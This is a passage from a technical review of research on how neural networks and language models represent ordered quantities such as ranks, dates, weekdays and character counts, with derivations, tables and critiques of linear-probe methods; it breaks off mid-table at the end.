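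But the problem above already includes this asymmetry, and its only solution has equal gaps, so the stretching must have another cause. In the example with four items, moving the outer two to −2 and 2 raises the sum of squares from 5 to 8.5, even though no margin requires the move.

One candidate is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The following derivation is new here and is not part of Singh's paper. Real training doesn't stop widening a gap once it reaches a fixed margin. It minimises a logistic loss, which keeps falling as the gap g widens, but more and more slowly. With weight decay of strength λ, the scores minimise

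Σ log(1 + e^(−gᵢ)) + λ · Σ sᵢ²

where gᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ is the gap just above item i. Let f(g) = σ(−g) = 1/(1 + e^g), which is the rate at which the loss still falls as a gap of size g widens. Setting the derivative with respect to a middle item's score to zero gives

f(gᵢ) = f(gᵢ₋₁) − 2λsᵢ

Above the centre, sᵢ is positive, so f(gᵢ) is smaller than f(gᵢ₋₁). Since f decreases as the gap grows, the gap above item i is wider than the gap below it. The gaps therefore widen from the centre towards the top and, by symmetry, towards the bottom. For six items with λ = 0.01, they are about 2.24, 1.75, 1.63, 1.75 and 2.24.

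The reason, close to Singh's intuition, is that widening an end gap moves only one item away from the centre, while widening the middle gap moves all of them. This matters only if the loss lets a wider gap in one place offset a narrower one elsewhere, which a fixed margin doesn't allow.

As λ shrinks, all the gaps grow, but for six items the end gaps stay only about 0.6 wider than the middle one. The spacing therefore becomes relatively more even, so comparing networks trained with different amounts of weight decay could test the explanation. The numbers probably won't match exactly, because the derivation keeps Singh's assumption of a fixed direction w and Singh's training method applies weight decay slightly differently.

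### One comparison that contradicts the order

Real training data may also contain comparisons that fit no order. Cheng and Lippl (2026) studied this case in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, using kernel ridge regression, a simplified model of a wide network in which only the last layer learns. Their model learns the neighbouring pairs of a list and one exception.

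For any pair outside the training data, they prove that the model's output is the difference between the two items' ranks, so its answers to these pairs can't form a cycle. For a pair in the training data, the output is a weighted average of the rank difference and the memorised answer. How much the model can memorise depends on how strongly its features mix the two items. If the features don't mix the items at all, the output for training pairs is also just the rank difference.

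Suppose the list runs from A down to G and the exception is that E beats C, which creates the cycle C > D > E > C. Without mixing, the model gives C, D and E the same rank, which spreads the error evenly around the cycle. With some mixing, it can memorise the exception, but it typically ranks the three in reverse, with E above D and D above C. It still ranks A above B and F above G. Comparisons between the two ends of the list, such as B against F, can be right or wrong depending on the mixing and the penalty on large weights.

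Cheng and Lippl also fine-tuned pretrained language models on ordered relations. These models mostly followed the transitive rule but made the kind of systematic mistakes the theory predicts. Training a model to treat a particular delay as worse than a particular injury may therefore also distort its comparisons of items that were not paired in the training examples.

### Digits, sizes and months in Qwen2.5-1.5B

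Singh tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had learned from ordinary text, on the digits 0 to 9 and on the months and size adjectives mentioned earlier. Singh ran each item through the frozen model separately, averaged the activations over the item's tokens, and checked how well the leading principal components and a linear probe recovered each item's rank.

The digits correlated with rank at about 0.81, but on the second component instead of the first. On the first component, the digit 0 lay far from the other nine. The correlation was 0.41 for the months and between these two values for the sizes. These results changed little from layer to layer, unlike in the small networks, where the line formed late in training.

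Singh makes conflicting statements about which domain is ordered most cleanly. In the results section, Singh writes that the model recovers the digits most cleanly, but then that the size adjectives form the tightest ordering. The closing summary ranks sizes above digits. The isolated 0 may explain the conflict, since the digits can correlate well with rank on one component without lying close to a line overall. The digits also had the least stable probe, with an R² below zero in some middle layers. It is unclear from these results whether digits or sizes are better ordered.

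Singh interprets the weak result for the months as a sign that they form a circle. This is plausible, but a correlation of 0.41 is poor evidence for it. With twelve random points, the best of three components would reach about 0.4 roughly half the time. A perfect circle in the two leading components would give a correlation of at least 0.56 on one of them. If 0.41 is the highest correlation for any of the months' components, as 0.81 appears to be for the digits, it fits neither a line nor a clean circle. The result for the digits is more reliable, because ten random points would reach 0.81 on one of three components only about 1% of the time.

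The probe directions for the three domains were nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between any two was between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. Singh concludes that the model has a separate direction for each kind of order instead of a single direction for "more". This is plausible, but a dozen items in 1,536 dimensions leave most of a probe's direction undetermined, so two probes could differ this much even if the domains partly shared a direction in the model.

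### When the order is only in the prompt

A prompt can also present an order that was not in the training data, without changing the network's weights. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, compared learning an order in training with learning it from the prompt, using small transformers and seven images of handwritten characters. When the order stayed fixed throughout training, a network trained only on neighbouring pairs also did well on distant pairs, and did better the farther apart the items were.

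In the second case, every prompt listed the neighbouring pairs of a newly shuffled order and ended with a question about one of them. The network learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its answer. On distant pairs it did no better than chance unless one of the items was at an end of the order. It could learn to infer distant pairs if training included them. It also inferred them after training on linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the input's entries.

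A hint about a line also helped large language models. Geerts and colleagues told seven of them to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle, and to answer only yes or no. Every model but the smallest gave more correct answers with the number line than with the circle.

The distance effect can also reverse. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on familiar orders, such as countries by population, and on new orders, given as prompt statements comparing the heights of invented people. In 15 of 18 models, distant pairs were easier in the familiar orders and harder in the new ones. Forty human participants showed the same reversal between an order they had practised and a new one. This suggests that people and models compare positions when they know an order and chain the given comparisons together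 when they don't.

Russin and colleagues then intervened on Qwen3-32B, whereas Singh's study did not intervene on its networks. When they erased the direction that encodes the rank of US states by population, the model became less accurate on this familiar order but could still reason through statements in the prompt. They also disabled the 32 attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens) that attended most to the relevant statements. This made the model worse at reasoning through the statements, but it could still use the familiar order.

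The two mechanisms conflict when a prompt contradicts what the model has learned. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and quantity, immediate answers were more accurate when the prompt gave the true order than when it gave a reversed one. Allowing more written reasoning improved accuracy on the reversed order in 98 of the 110.

### A scrambled week

*Context is King* (David and Fomin, July 2026) examines how such a conflict affects the activations. The prompts put the weekdays in a scrambled cycle, for example with Monday right after Wednesday, and stated that the normal order didn't apply.

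For each weekday, they averaged the activation on the prompt's last token over many questions, then measured the distance between each pair of the seven averages. They calculated the Spearman correlation between these distances and the number of steps between the days, once for the imposed order and once for the usual week. The table gives the correlations averaged over ten scrambled orders.

| Model | Fit to the imposed order | Fit to the usual week |
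|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.24 |

In all four Gemma models and the largest Qwen model, the geometry matched the order imposed by the prompt and showed almost no trace of the usual weekday order. Qwen-9B mostly kept the usual order, and in Llama-3.1-8B the fit to the imposed order was only 0.08. In the two largest models, the imposed order also appeared, though less strongly, when the prompt just mentioned a day or included it in a short story.

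The result depends on which token's activation is measured. In Gemma-31B, the activation on the weekday's own token still followed the usual order of the week, but by the end of the sentence the activation followed the imposed order. A probe could therefore find two contradictory orders in a single run of the model.

A repeating week is a cyclic order, so David and Fomin also specified a linear order that does not return to the first day. They measured how many dimensions the seven averages effectively occupied, where 1 would be a perfect line. Gemma-31B came fairly close at 1.5, but Qwen-27B remained at 2.7.

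The models' internal geometry matched the imposed order better than their answers did. When asked for the next day in that order, the larger models were always right. But when asked for the day one to six steps ahead and told to answer immediately, Gemma-31B was right 57% of the time and Qwen-27B 44%, although both were nearly perfect on the usual week. When the prompt told them to write out each step, they reached 100% and 99%. These questions require counting steps, so they don't directly measure how well the models can tell which of two days comes first.

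David and Fomin also replaced one weekday's activation with another's while the model ran. In every case they tried, Gemma-31B then answered with the day that follows the substitute, using the scrambled order if the prompt imposed one and the usual order otherwise. So the model reads the day's identity from the activation and applies the order that the prompt sets. As David and Fomin acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the circular arrangement to do this, because they swapped whole activations instead of moving them around the circle.

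### Networks built to be monotone

Engineers can also build an order into the network instead of relying on training. Joseph Sill published an early design for monotone networks in 1997. A simple way to build a monotone network is to give the quantity its own input and allow only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions on every path from that input to the output. Increasing the quantity can then never lower the output. Rounding doesn't break this guarantee if the computer always adds in the same sequence.

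However, when a chemical spill is described in text, the network has to work out the size of the spill before such a guarantee can apply. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) separates these two steps. The task is to assign a described proportion to one of eight categories, from "none" to "all". An added layer turns the language model's last activation into a single number between 0 and 1 and picks the category whose centre is nearest. Because the centres are in order, raising the number can only move the answer up or leave it unchanged.

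The guarantee covers the step from the number to the category, but not the step from the text to the number. On 200 pairs of sentences about different proportions, the layer's answers still violated the order in 3.6% of pairs, compared with 9.1% for an ordinary classifier. The guarantee also doesn't cover the ordinary classifier that Zhang and Alanwar train alongside the layer. On the main benchmark, that classifier violated the order in 10.8% of pairs, about as often as one trained alone.

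Rank-consistent classifiers have a different guarantee, which is that their answers about a single item don't contradict each other. CORAL, for example, turns a scale of five grades into four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a harm is above grade 2. It derives all four answers from one score, so it can't place a harm above grade 3 but not above grade 2. The score can still be wrong, and in Zhang and Alanwar's tests, CORAL violated the order in 8.2% of pairs with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.6% with a 14-billion-parameter model.

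Extracting the quantity from text is also the main difficulty for Zhang and Alanwar's own layer. When sentences only implied a proportion, with phrases such as "vast majority", the layer chose the right category 15.8% of the time, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing. When they gave it the true proportion, it was right 73.3% of the time and never off by more than one category.

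## Probes on trained models: dates and years

Ordinary language models have no layer that guarantees an order, so researchers use probes to test whether their representations are ordered, often with dates. But a linear probe can predict dates well even when the activations contain no order, because the order can come from the probe.

### How a probe can supply the order

Suppose the average activations for four grades of severity are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Each average is equally far from the other three, so grade 1 is no closer to grade 2 than to grade 4. A probe with the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 still returns the right grade for each average. If the grades are relabeled 3, 1, 4 and 2, a probe with those weights fits the scrambled order equally well.

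This works whenever the averages are affinely independent, which for four points means that they don't all lie in one plane. Call the averages x₁ to x₄ and the labels y₁ to y₄. The probe needs weights w and a constant b such that w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i. Subtracting the first equation from the other three leaves

w·(xᵢ − x₁) = yᵢ − y₁, for i = 2, 3, 4

The three differences are linearly independent, so these equations have a solution for any labels. Setting b = y₁ − w·x₁ then satisfies the first equation too. The same argument applies to k values, and a 4,096-dimensional space can contain up to 4,097 affinely independent points.

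If the four averages instead lie on a line at equal steps, a probe still fits 1, 2, 3, 4 perfectly, but its R² for 3, 1, 4, 2 is zero. Testing a probe on scrambled labels can therefore show whether the order comes from the activations. Real averages never lie exactly on a line, and even a slight bend makes a perfect fit to scrambled labels possible. But such a fit needs very large weights, which also magnify the noise in individual activations. A fair comparison puts the same penalty on the weights for both sets of labels and scores both probes on new activations.

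### Relabelled positions in a prompt

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied stories with three entities and four facts about each. In one story, a boot, a radio and a chair each have one country that makes them, one that designs them, one that imports them and one that bans them. Every country name gets an entity number from 1 to 3 and a relation number from 1 to 4, in the order the story introduces them. A linear method recovered both numbers almost perfectly from the middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models.

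Dai and colleagues then replaced the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 with other rising sequences, such as 1, 3, 9, 27 and 1, 5, 30, 100. The fit was nearly as good, and they concluded that the activations preserve the order of the positions but not their exact numbers.

The result doesn't establish this. If the model merely keeps the four relations apart, their averages are affinely independent, and a probe can fit 9, 1, 27, 3 as well as 1, 3, 9, 27. The small number of directions isn't evidence for it either. The fit levelled off at two to five, and five are enough for unordered categories, with three separating the four relations and two more separating the three entities.

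Dai and colleagues included a baseline with random labels. If each token gets its own random label, a poor fit shows only that the activations distinguish the relations. Their relabelling test lacks the necessary control, which would give every token of one relation the same wrong number. They also moved activations from one relation's average towards the next, and the model's answers changed to match. This is good evidence that the model uses the relation's identity, but the same intervention would also work for unordered categories.

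Another control is to leave out a value when fitting the probe and then predict it. This needs more than four values. In the example with one entry per grade, a probe fitted to grades 1, 2 and 4 has no information about grade 3, so it predicts the average label, 2.33. That lies between 2 and 4, so the ranking is right by accident. The same happens with grade 2. The ranking is wrong only when an end grade is left out, since the probe predicts 3 for grade 1 and 2 for grade 4.

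### The 2023 probes on Llama-2

Years have many more possible values. Gurnee and Tegmark, whose probe for years of death was described earlier, built two other datasets of dates: 31,321 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They compared the linear probe with a nonlinear network of 256 units. The table gives R² on new items, using activations from 60% of the way through each Llama-2 model.

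| Model | Probe | Deaths | Releases | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | linear | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| | nonlinear | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.467 |
| 13 billion | linear | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| | nonlinear | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.656 |
| 70 billion | linear | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |
| | nonlinear | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.739 |

Larger models gave better predictions, and the nonlinear probe added almost nothing. An R² of 0.746 means the typical error is about half the standard deviation of the true dates. For headlines spread evenly over the period, that would be about a year and a half.

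Gurnee and Tegmark found that a linear probe extracts nearly everything a nonlinear one can, and took this as strong evidence that the models represent time linearly. But a linear probe can also perfectly read a code with a separate entry for each date, so the comparison can't show that the model itself puts the dates in order.

They also varied the prompt. Asking for the date made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name or writing the name in capitals made the predictions clearly worse. When they left one kind of work, such as books, out of the probe's training data, the errors on that kind grew but the rank correlation stayed high, because the probe had shifted the whole group earlier or later. It could therefore rank the books correctly among themselves and still put a book before a film that came out first.

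### Whether the model stores only the century

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection to their own results. A model might have a separate feature for membership of each country, and a probe could then build a map by assigning each feature the coordinates of that country's centre. The model would represent which country a place is in, but the countries' locations would be encoded only in the probe. Similarly, a model might have a separate feature for each century, and a probe could assign a year to each one.

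The difference barely affects R². If deaths are spread evenly over 3,000 years, as in the earlier example, a probe that always predicts the midpoint of the correct century has a typical error of about 29 years and an R² of about 0.999. So a code with no order among the centuries could score higher than any result in the table.

To test this, they left out whole blocks of data when fitting the probe: a century of deaths, a decade of releases or a year of headlines. They measured proximity error, the share of all items whose predictions lie closer to an item's true date than its own prediction does. Guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the block raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119 for deaths, from 0.105 to 0.122 for releases and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. The error rose more for countries on a world map, from 0.071 to 0.164.

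If each century had only its own unrelated feature, a probe trained without one century would have no weight for that century's feature and would make the same default guess wherever it fell in time. The small rise in error is good evidence against this. It doesn't rule out features that cross the boundaries between blocks, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. A feature for the late Middle Ages, for example, could help a probe place the fifteenth century between its neighbours. Such features would overlap in chronological order, but the model might still have no single direction for "later". Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each date as a mixture of the nearest ones.

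The result also gives little evidence about order within a century. For a typical person, about 12% of all predictions were closer to the true date than the prediction for that person. Since the dataset has at most 350 people per decade, no century contains more than about 9% of the people in the dataset. The errors are therefore too large to show that the model represents which of two contemporaries died first.

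### Why rank correlation rises before R²

The rank correlation of probes restricted to a few principal components rose before their R², as one would expect if a leading component has the right order but the wrong spacing.

In the earlier example, a direction gives 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 equally spaced scores, so the rank correlation is perfect but R² is much lower. If further components separate the middle items from the outer ones, the probe can use them to correct the spacing. This raises R² but cannot improve the rank correlation.

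Restricting the components also limits the probe's ability to fit an order that the representations lack. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the components without looking at the dates and found the features for time within about the top dozen. A linear probe on 12 components can fit any labels for at most 13 affinely independent averages, which is too few for 30 unordered centuries. The restriction therefore constrains the probe for death years, but not for release dates, which span only about eight decades, or for headlines, which span eleven years.

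To test whether the model uses these dates, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons whose weights resembled the probe's direction. One neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. When they fixed its activation at different values while the model completed prompts saying that a work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for a song, a film and a book. The neuron's weights came from ordinary training rather than from fitting dates, but the researchers selected it from a very large number of neurons.

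### Linearity and reasoning in five languages

If a straight timeline helps a model reason, models with straighter timelines should answer questions about dates more accurately. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with 750 English questions that asked models to add or subtract dates, convert times between time zones, or say how an event related to a date. The researchers translated the questions into four other languages and wrote the dates in four formats, which produced 15,000 questions.

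They measured linearity by averaging each model's activations for each year from 1990 to 2024 and recording the R² of a linear probe. They did the same for months and days. The table gives the correlation across models between overall linearity and average accuracy.

| Language | Correlation |
|---|---|
| English | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 0.75 |
| German | 0.44 |
| Arabic | 0.34 |
| Hausa | 0.10 |

The year was generally the best predictor among the three components, perhaps partly because months repeat in a cycle, which a straight line fits poorly.

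Bhatia and colleagues compared linearity with another possible cause of errors, the way models split dates into tokens. One model's tokeniser broke the Hausa month *Oktoba* into three pieces and 2034 into four digits. For date arithmetic, the correlation between this fragmentation and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. In a regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models, linearity was the stronger predictor in English, German and Chinese, while fragmentation was stronger in Arabic and Hausa. The researchers suggest that the geometry matters only once a model can recover the parts of a date.

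This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge. A better-trained model may have both straighter timelines and more correct answers without one causing the other. The differences between languages are also uncertain. If each correlation comes from 19 models, the 95% intervals run from about 0.49 to 0.91 for English and from −0.02 to 0.74 for German, which overlap. The low-resource group includes only two languages.

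The measure of linearity is also a problem, because 35 yearly averages in a space of a thousand or more dimensions will normally be affinely independent. The ordinary linear regression that Bhatia and colleagues describe would then reach an R² of 1 for every model, and a constant can't correlate with anything. The scores must therefore depend on some further restriction, but the paper describes no held-out years. Without them or a comparison with scrambled years, it is hard to tell how much of the R² reflects order. The 35 years are also a narrow sample for questions that include dates as early as 1352.

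Accuracy is an imperfect measure too. GPT-4o answered 71% of the Arabic questions correctly but only 54% of the English ones, and Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter model averaged 17% while its 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42%. These gaps may reflect the form of the answers as much as the reasoning. Most of the tasks also require exact amounts of time, so a model could order every year correctly and still fail them.

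### Distance from the present

Models may also judge the gap between two years by how far each lies from the present. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, which gave a million ratings per model. They converted the ratings to distances and compared these with three formulas. One takes the difference between the logarithms of the years, as in earlier work on how models compare plain numbers. Another counts how many digits have to change. The third measures each year from a reference year R, which they set to 2025:

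- if both years are on the same side of R, distance = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||
- if they are on opposite sides, distance = |log|R − i| + log|R − j||

The years 1925 and 2015 are 100 and 10 years before the reference year, 2025, so the distance between them in base-10 logarithms is 2 − 1 = 1. The distance between 1525 and 1625 is only about 0.1, even though they are a century apart. Recent years are therefore easier to tell apart than years far from the present.

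The reference formula was the best fit for six of the ten models whose ratings any formula could predict. Its highest R² was 0.63, for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 0.54 for the plain logarithm. Its lead was much smaller for some models, and the plain logarithm fitted Gemini 2.0 Flash better.

The evidence for 2025 specifically is weak. Li and colleagues fixed that year in advance, and a separate estimate from the ratings put the reference year between 2010 and 2024 in the five models where it was fairly clear. For GPT-4o, the 2025 formula also fit best when the prompt called the same values numbers instead of years. This may be because numbers in this range look like years, or because the formula captures something other than time. Overall, the ratings support a rough anchor near the present in several larger models.

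### Why distance alone folds the timeline

In the same study, Li and colleagues found neurons that responded more strongly to years than to the same values labelled as numbers. In several models, the average activation of these neurons was lowest near the reference year and rose in both directions. They fitted this activation with α·log|2025 − x| + β, where x is the year, separately for the past and the future. In one late layer of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the fit explained about 76% of the variation in activation across past years.

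A code that contains only distance from the reference year gives 1925 and 2125 the same activation when the reference is 2025, so no probe can recover which is later. Reading a larger distance as "earlier" orders past years correctly but reverses the order of future years. The formula for the similarity ratings avoids this problem because it treats pairs of years on opposite sides of the reference differently.

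A linear probe can't put all years in order from their distance to the present, even with an extra entry that marks future years, because it must give distance a single weight. A negative weight orders past years correctly but ranks 2125 below 2035, while a positive weight orders future years correctly but reverses past ones. The marker can't fix this because it shifts all future years by the same amount.

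Neurons that respond differently to past and future years can solve this. In an invented example, the first neuron's activation is the base-10 logarithm of the distance. The second neuron's activation is twice that value for past years and the same value for future years.

| Year | Distance from 2025 | First neuron | Second neuron | 3 × first − 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 100 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
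| 2015 | 10 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2035 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2125 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first neuron alone does not distinguish the two sides, but the weighted sum puts all four years in order. Li and colleagues found that the neurons responded differently to the past and the future, so the models may contain enough information to put years from both sides in order. But their probes predicted the three distance formulas, not which of two years came later.

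The earlier probes also can't show whether models represent a date itself or its distance from the present. The deaths, releases and headlines all date from 2020 or before, and the years in the multilingual study end in 2024. When every date is in the past, distance from the present decreases as the date gets later, so a probe can recover the correct order from distance by flipping its sign. A stronger test would fit a probe to past years and then check whether it ranks 2030, 2060 and 2100 in the correct order.

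### Token counts and clock time

Durations are also ordered, but a language model has no clock to measure them. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) proposed that models infer elapsed time from the number of tokens. If a model writes at a constant speed, the time it takes equals the number of tokens multiplied by the seconds per token. This rule fails while the model waits for a user, who may take an hour to write three words or paste in ten pages at once.

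Six models were given 300 pairs of chatbot replies of very different lengths and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. In the basic condition, the prompt explained that the same model had written both at a constant speed. Other conditions added token counts, or timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time, which made the shorter reply the correct answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

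| Model | Text only | Token counts | Conflicting timestamps | Conflicting timestamps and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 79.7 | 99.4 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 66.8 | 92.7 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama 70B | 91.3 | 99.9 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| Qwen 72B | 83.8 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 70B | 87.9 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| QwQ 32B | 91.5 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

All six models associated longer text with more time. When the timestamps conflicted with the token counts, the two smallest models usually still chose the longer reply, so their accuracy was far below the 50% expected from guessing. Two other models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly always followed the timestamps.

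The task requires only ordering texts by length, so a model can get every pair right without representing how many seconds a token takes or whether any time has passed since its last message. Wang and colleagues also found that most models gave shorter answers when the user claimed to be in a hurry, by about 11% on average for simple science questions and 6% for the hardest questions. But the models may have treated the user's hurry as a request for brevity.

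In another test, models had to find a bomb on a grid before it exploded, and every 500 tokens of reasoning used up five seconds. Two of the four models wrote steadily less as time ran out, while one hardly changed. The prompt included the remaining time at every step, so the models didn't have to track it.

### How long an event feels

How long an event feels can differ from how long it lasts. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (Bao and Srikumar, August 2026) turns five illusions from psychology into 6,684 pairs of short stories. The two events in each pair last equally long, and the question is which felt longer. In one pair, a woman spends an evening either doing household tasks or watching a ceiling fan. According to psychological research, the evening with the fan should feel longer to her, but the evening of tasks should feel longer to someone reading about them, because a few seconds full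 of events seem longer than a few empty ones.

The two evenings are equal by the clock, but they rank in opposite orders from the two points of view. These rankings are compatible because the character's time and the reader's time are different quantities. A consistency test must specify which quantity it measures, or it will count a correct change of perspective as a reversal.

Sixty people judged a smaller, hand-edited set of 250 pairs and showed the predicted effects in seven of the ten combinations of illusion and perspective. The 14 models leaned the same way wherever people did, but more strongly. On average, the proportion of choices that went to the predicted story was 0.17 higher for the models than for people. For busy and empty intervals, the difference between the two perspectives was 0.40 in the models and 0.14 in people.

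Bao and Srikumar measured only the models' outputs, so the activations could contain a scale of felt duration or just associations with particular words. To test the effect of wording, they rewrote the stories without terms that named or evaluated the manipulation. Three of the five illusions hardly changed, and the tendency to judge unfamiliar tasks as longer weakened but stayed well above chance. But the models' preference for the empty interval from the character's point of view fell towards chance. Some of the ordering by felt duration therefore depends on the words of the story, although removing those words may also have weakened the difference between the events.

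## Geometry of numbers and counts: lines, curves and circles

A linear probe scores items along one direction, but a network can arrange them in perfect order along a curve that doubles back relative to that direction. Counts and numbers are good cases for studying this because their correct order is known exactly.

### Nine points on a circle

Suppose a network places nine grades of severity on a circle of radius 1, with 30 degrees between neighbours. The horizontal coordinate of each point is the cosine of its angle.

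| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | 180° | 210° | 240° |
| Horizontal coordinate | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 |

The coordinate falls until grade 7 and then rises. Ranking by it gets 30 of the 36 pairs right, reverses four and ties two, and its Spearman correlation with the true order is still 0.84 in absolute value. The grades are still in order around the circle. A path that starts at grade 1 and always moves to the nearest unvisited point passes through all nine grades in sequence.

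Choosing a different axis in the same plane doesn't fix this. Along any axis, a circle rises for half its length and falls for the other half. The nine points cover two thirds of the circle, so at most seven can be in strict order. If the points also climbed in a third dimension, like a spiral staircase, the vertical direction would order all nine. In a real activation space, a linear probe can often find such a direction even though the points don't lie on a line.

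Numbers form curves of this kind in real models. In *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) plotted the embeddings of the numbers 1 to 100 in ALBERT, an older family of language models, on their first two principal components. The numbers traced a rough horseshoe, with larger numbers closer together and 100 far from its neighbours. On the first component alone, the words *first* to *seventh* were in order in all eight versions of the model, while *eighth*, *ninth* and *tenth* were close together and their order often varied between versions. A curve that bends back at the end would produce this pattern, but so would noise in the embeddings of rarer words.

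### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

The most detailed study of such a curve is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026). They examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than individual characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits. They tested it on prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

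A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the representation was far from straight. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, or one-dimensional manifold, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance.

They also used an automated method to break each activation into a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 10 million. Ten features tracked the count, each active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts. The features resemble place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. A search for neurons or features that rise steadily with the count would have missed most of this code, because the order is encoded in the sequence of overlapping ranges.

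Activations for neighbouring counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for still more distant counts are slightly similar again, so similarity isn't a simple guide to order either. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled the rest. Ringing therefore follows from packing many distinct values into few dimensions and doesn't indicate a fault in the order.

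The curve preserves coarse order better than fine order. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the exact count, and the classifiers were typically off by about 5 characters. As with the date probes, errors of this size would often put neighbouring counts such as 41 and 42 in the wrong order.

### Why a curve is useful

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. First, to keep 150 counts apart on a straight ray from the origin, the model would need either very long vectors for the high counts or very small gaps between counts. Second, transformers rescale activations to a standard length between steps, which removes much of the difference between points on the same ray. Points on a curve can have similar lengths and still be far apart.

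The other reason is that a curve makes comparison easier. An attention head decides which earlier token to read from by transforming two activations and taking their dot product, the same calculation as projecting an activation on a direction. Imagine a circle with one degree per character, where a count i lies at angle i and a line width k at angle k. If the head rotates the counts by 10 degrees, the dot product is

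score = cos(k − i − 10)

This dot product reaches its maximum of 1 when exactly ten characters remain, whatever the line width. If counts and widths were represented along a straight line, the dot product would instead be proportional to i × k. A count of 40 on a 50-character line would give 2,000, and a count of 90 on a 150-character line would give 13,500. The larger product would belong to the line with 60 characters left rather than the one with 10, so no threshold on it could detect the end of a line.

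The model applies a transformation close to the rotation. Before it, the directions for counts and line widths were weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, one head aligned each count almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The circle in the example gives an imprecise signal, because the score is still 0.94 with 30 characters left. Bending the curve through more dimensions makes the score fall faster.

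Several heads use different offsets because one head can't cover the whole range. For example, one head's output was nearly the same for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but adding the outputs of three heads separated the two cases. Later layers place the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

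Gurnee and colleagues also showed that the model uses the curve. When they replaced the average activation for one count with the average for another, it changed whether the model started a new line, even when they altered only the six-dimensional part. Deleting that part mainly made the model worse at predicting line breaks. The study covers one model and one task, but it traces a quantity from input to output more completely than the date probes did.

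The count is not fully stable. Inserting the characters @@ into a passage drew attention heads away from the previous line break, which they normally attend to, and made the model less likely to start a new line where it should. The symbol marks positions in records of code changes, where restarting the count could make sense. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mostly related to code.

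### Four other quantities in open models

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested in July 2026 whether other quantities have a similar geometry. They studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on four tasks:

- how many brackets are open at a given point
- how far a line of Python code is indented
- which row and column of a table a token is in
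- the magnitude of a number, meaning its power of ten.

The table gives the range of the best probe scores across the three models, the number of principal components that explain 90% of the variance among the averages, and the number of monotone features among the top 20 in the two Gemma models. The probe score is accuracy on held-out data, except for magnitude, where it is R².

| Quantity | Levels | Probe score | Components | Monotone features |
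|---|---|---|---|---|
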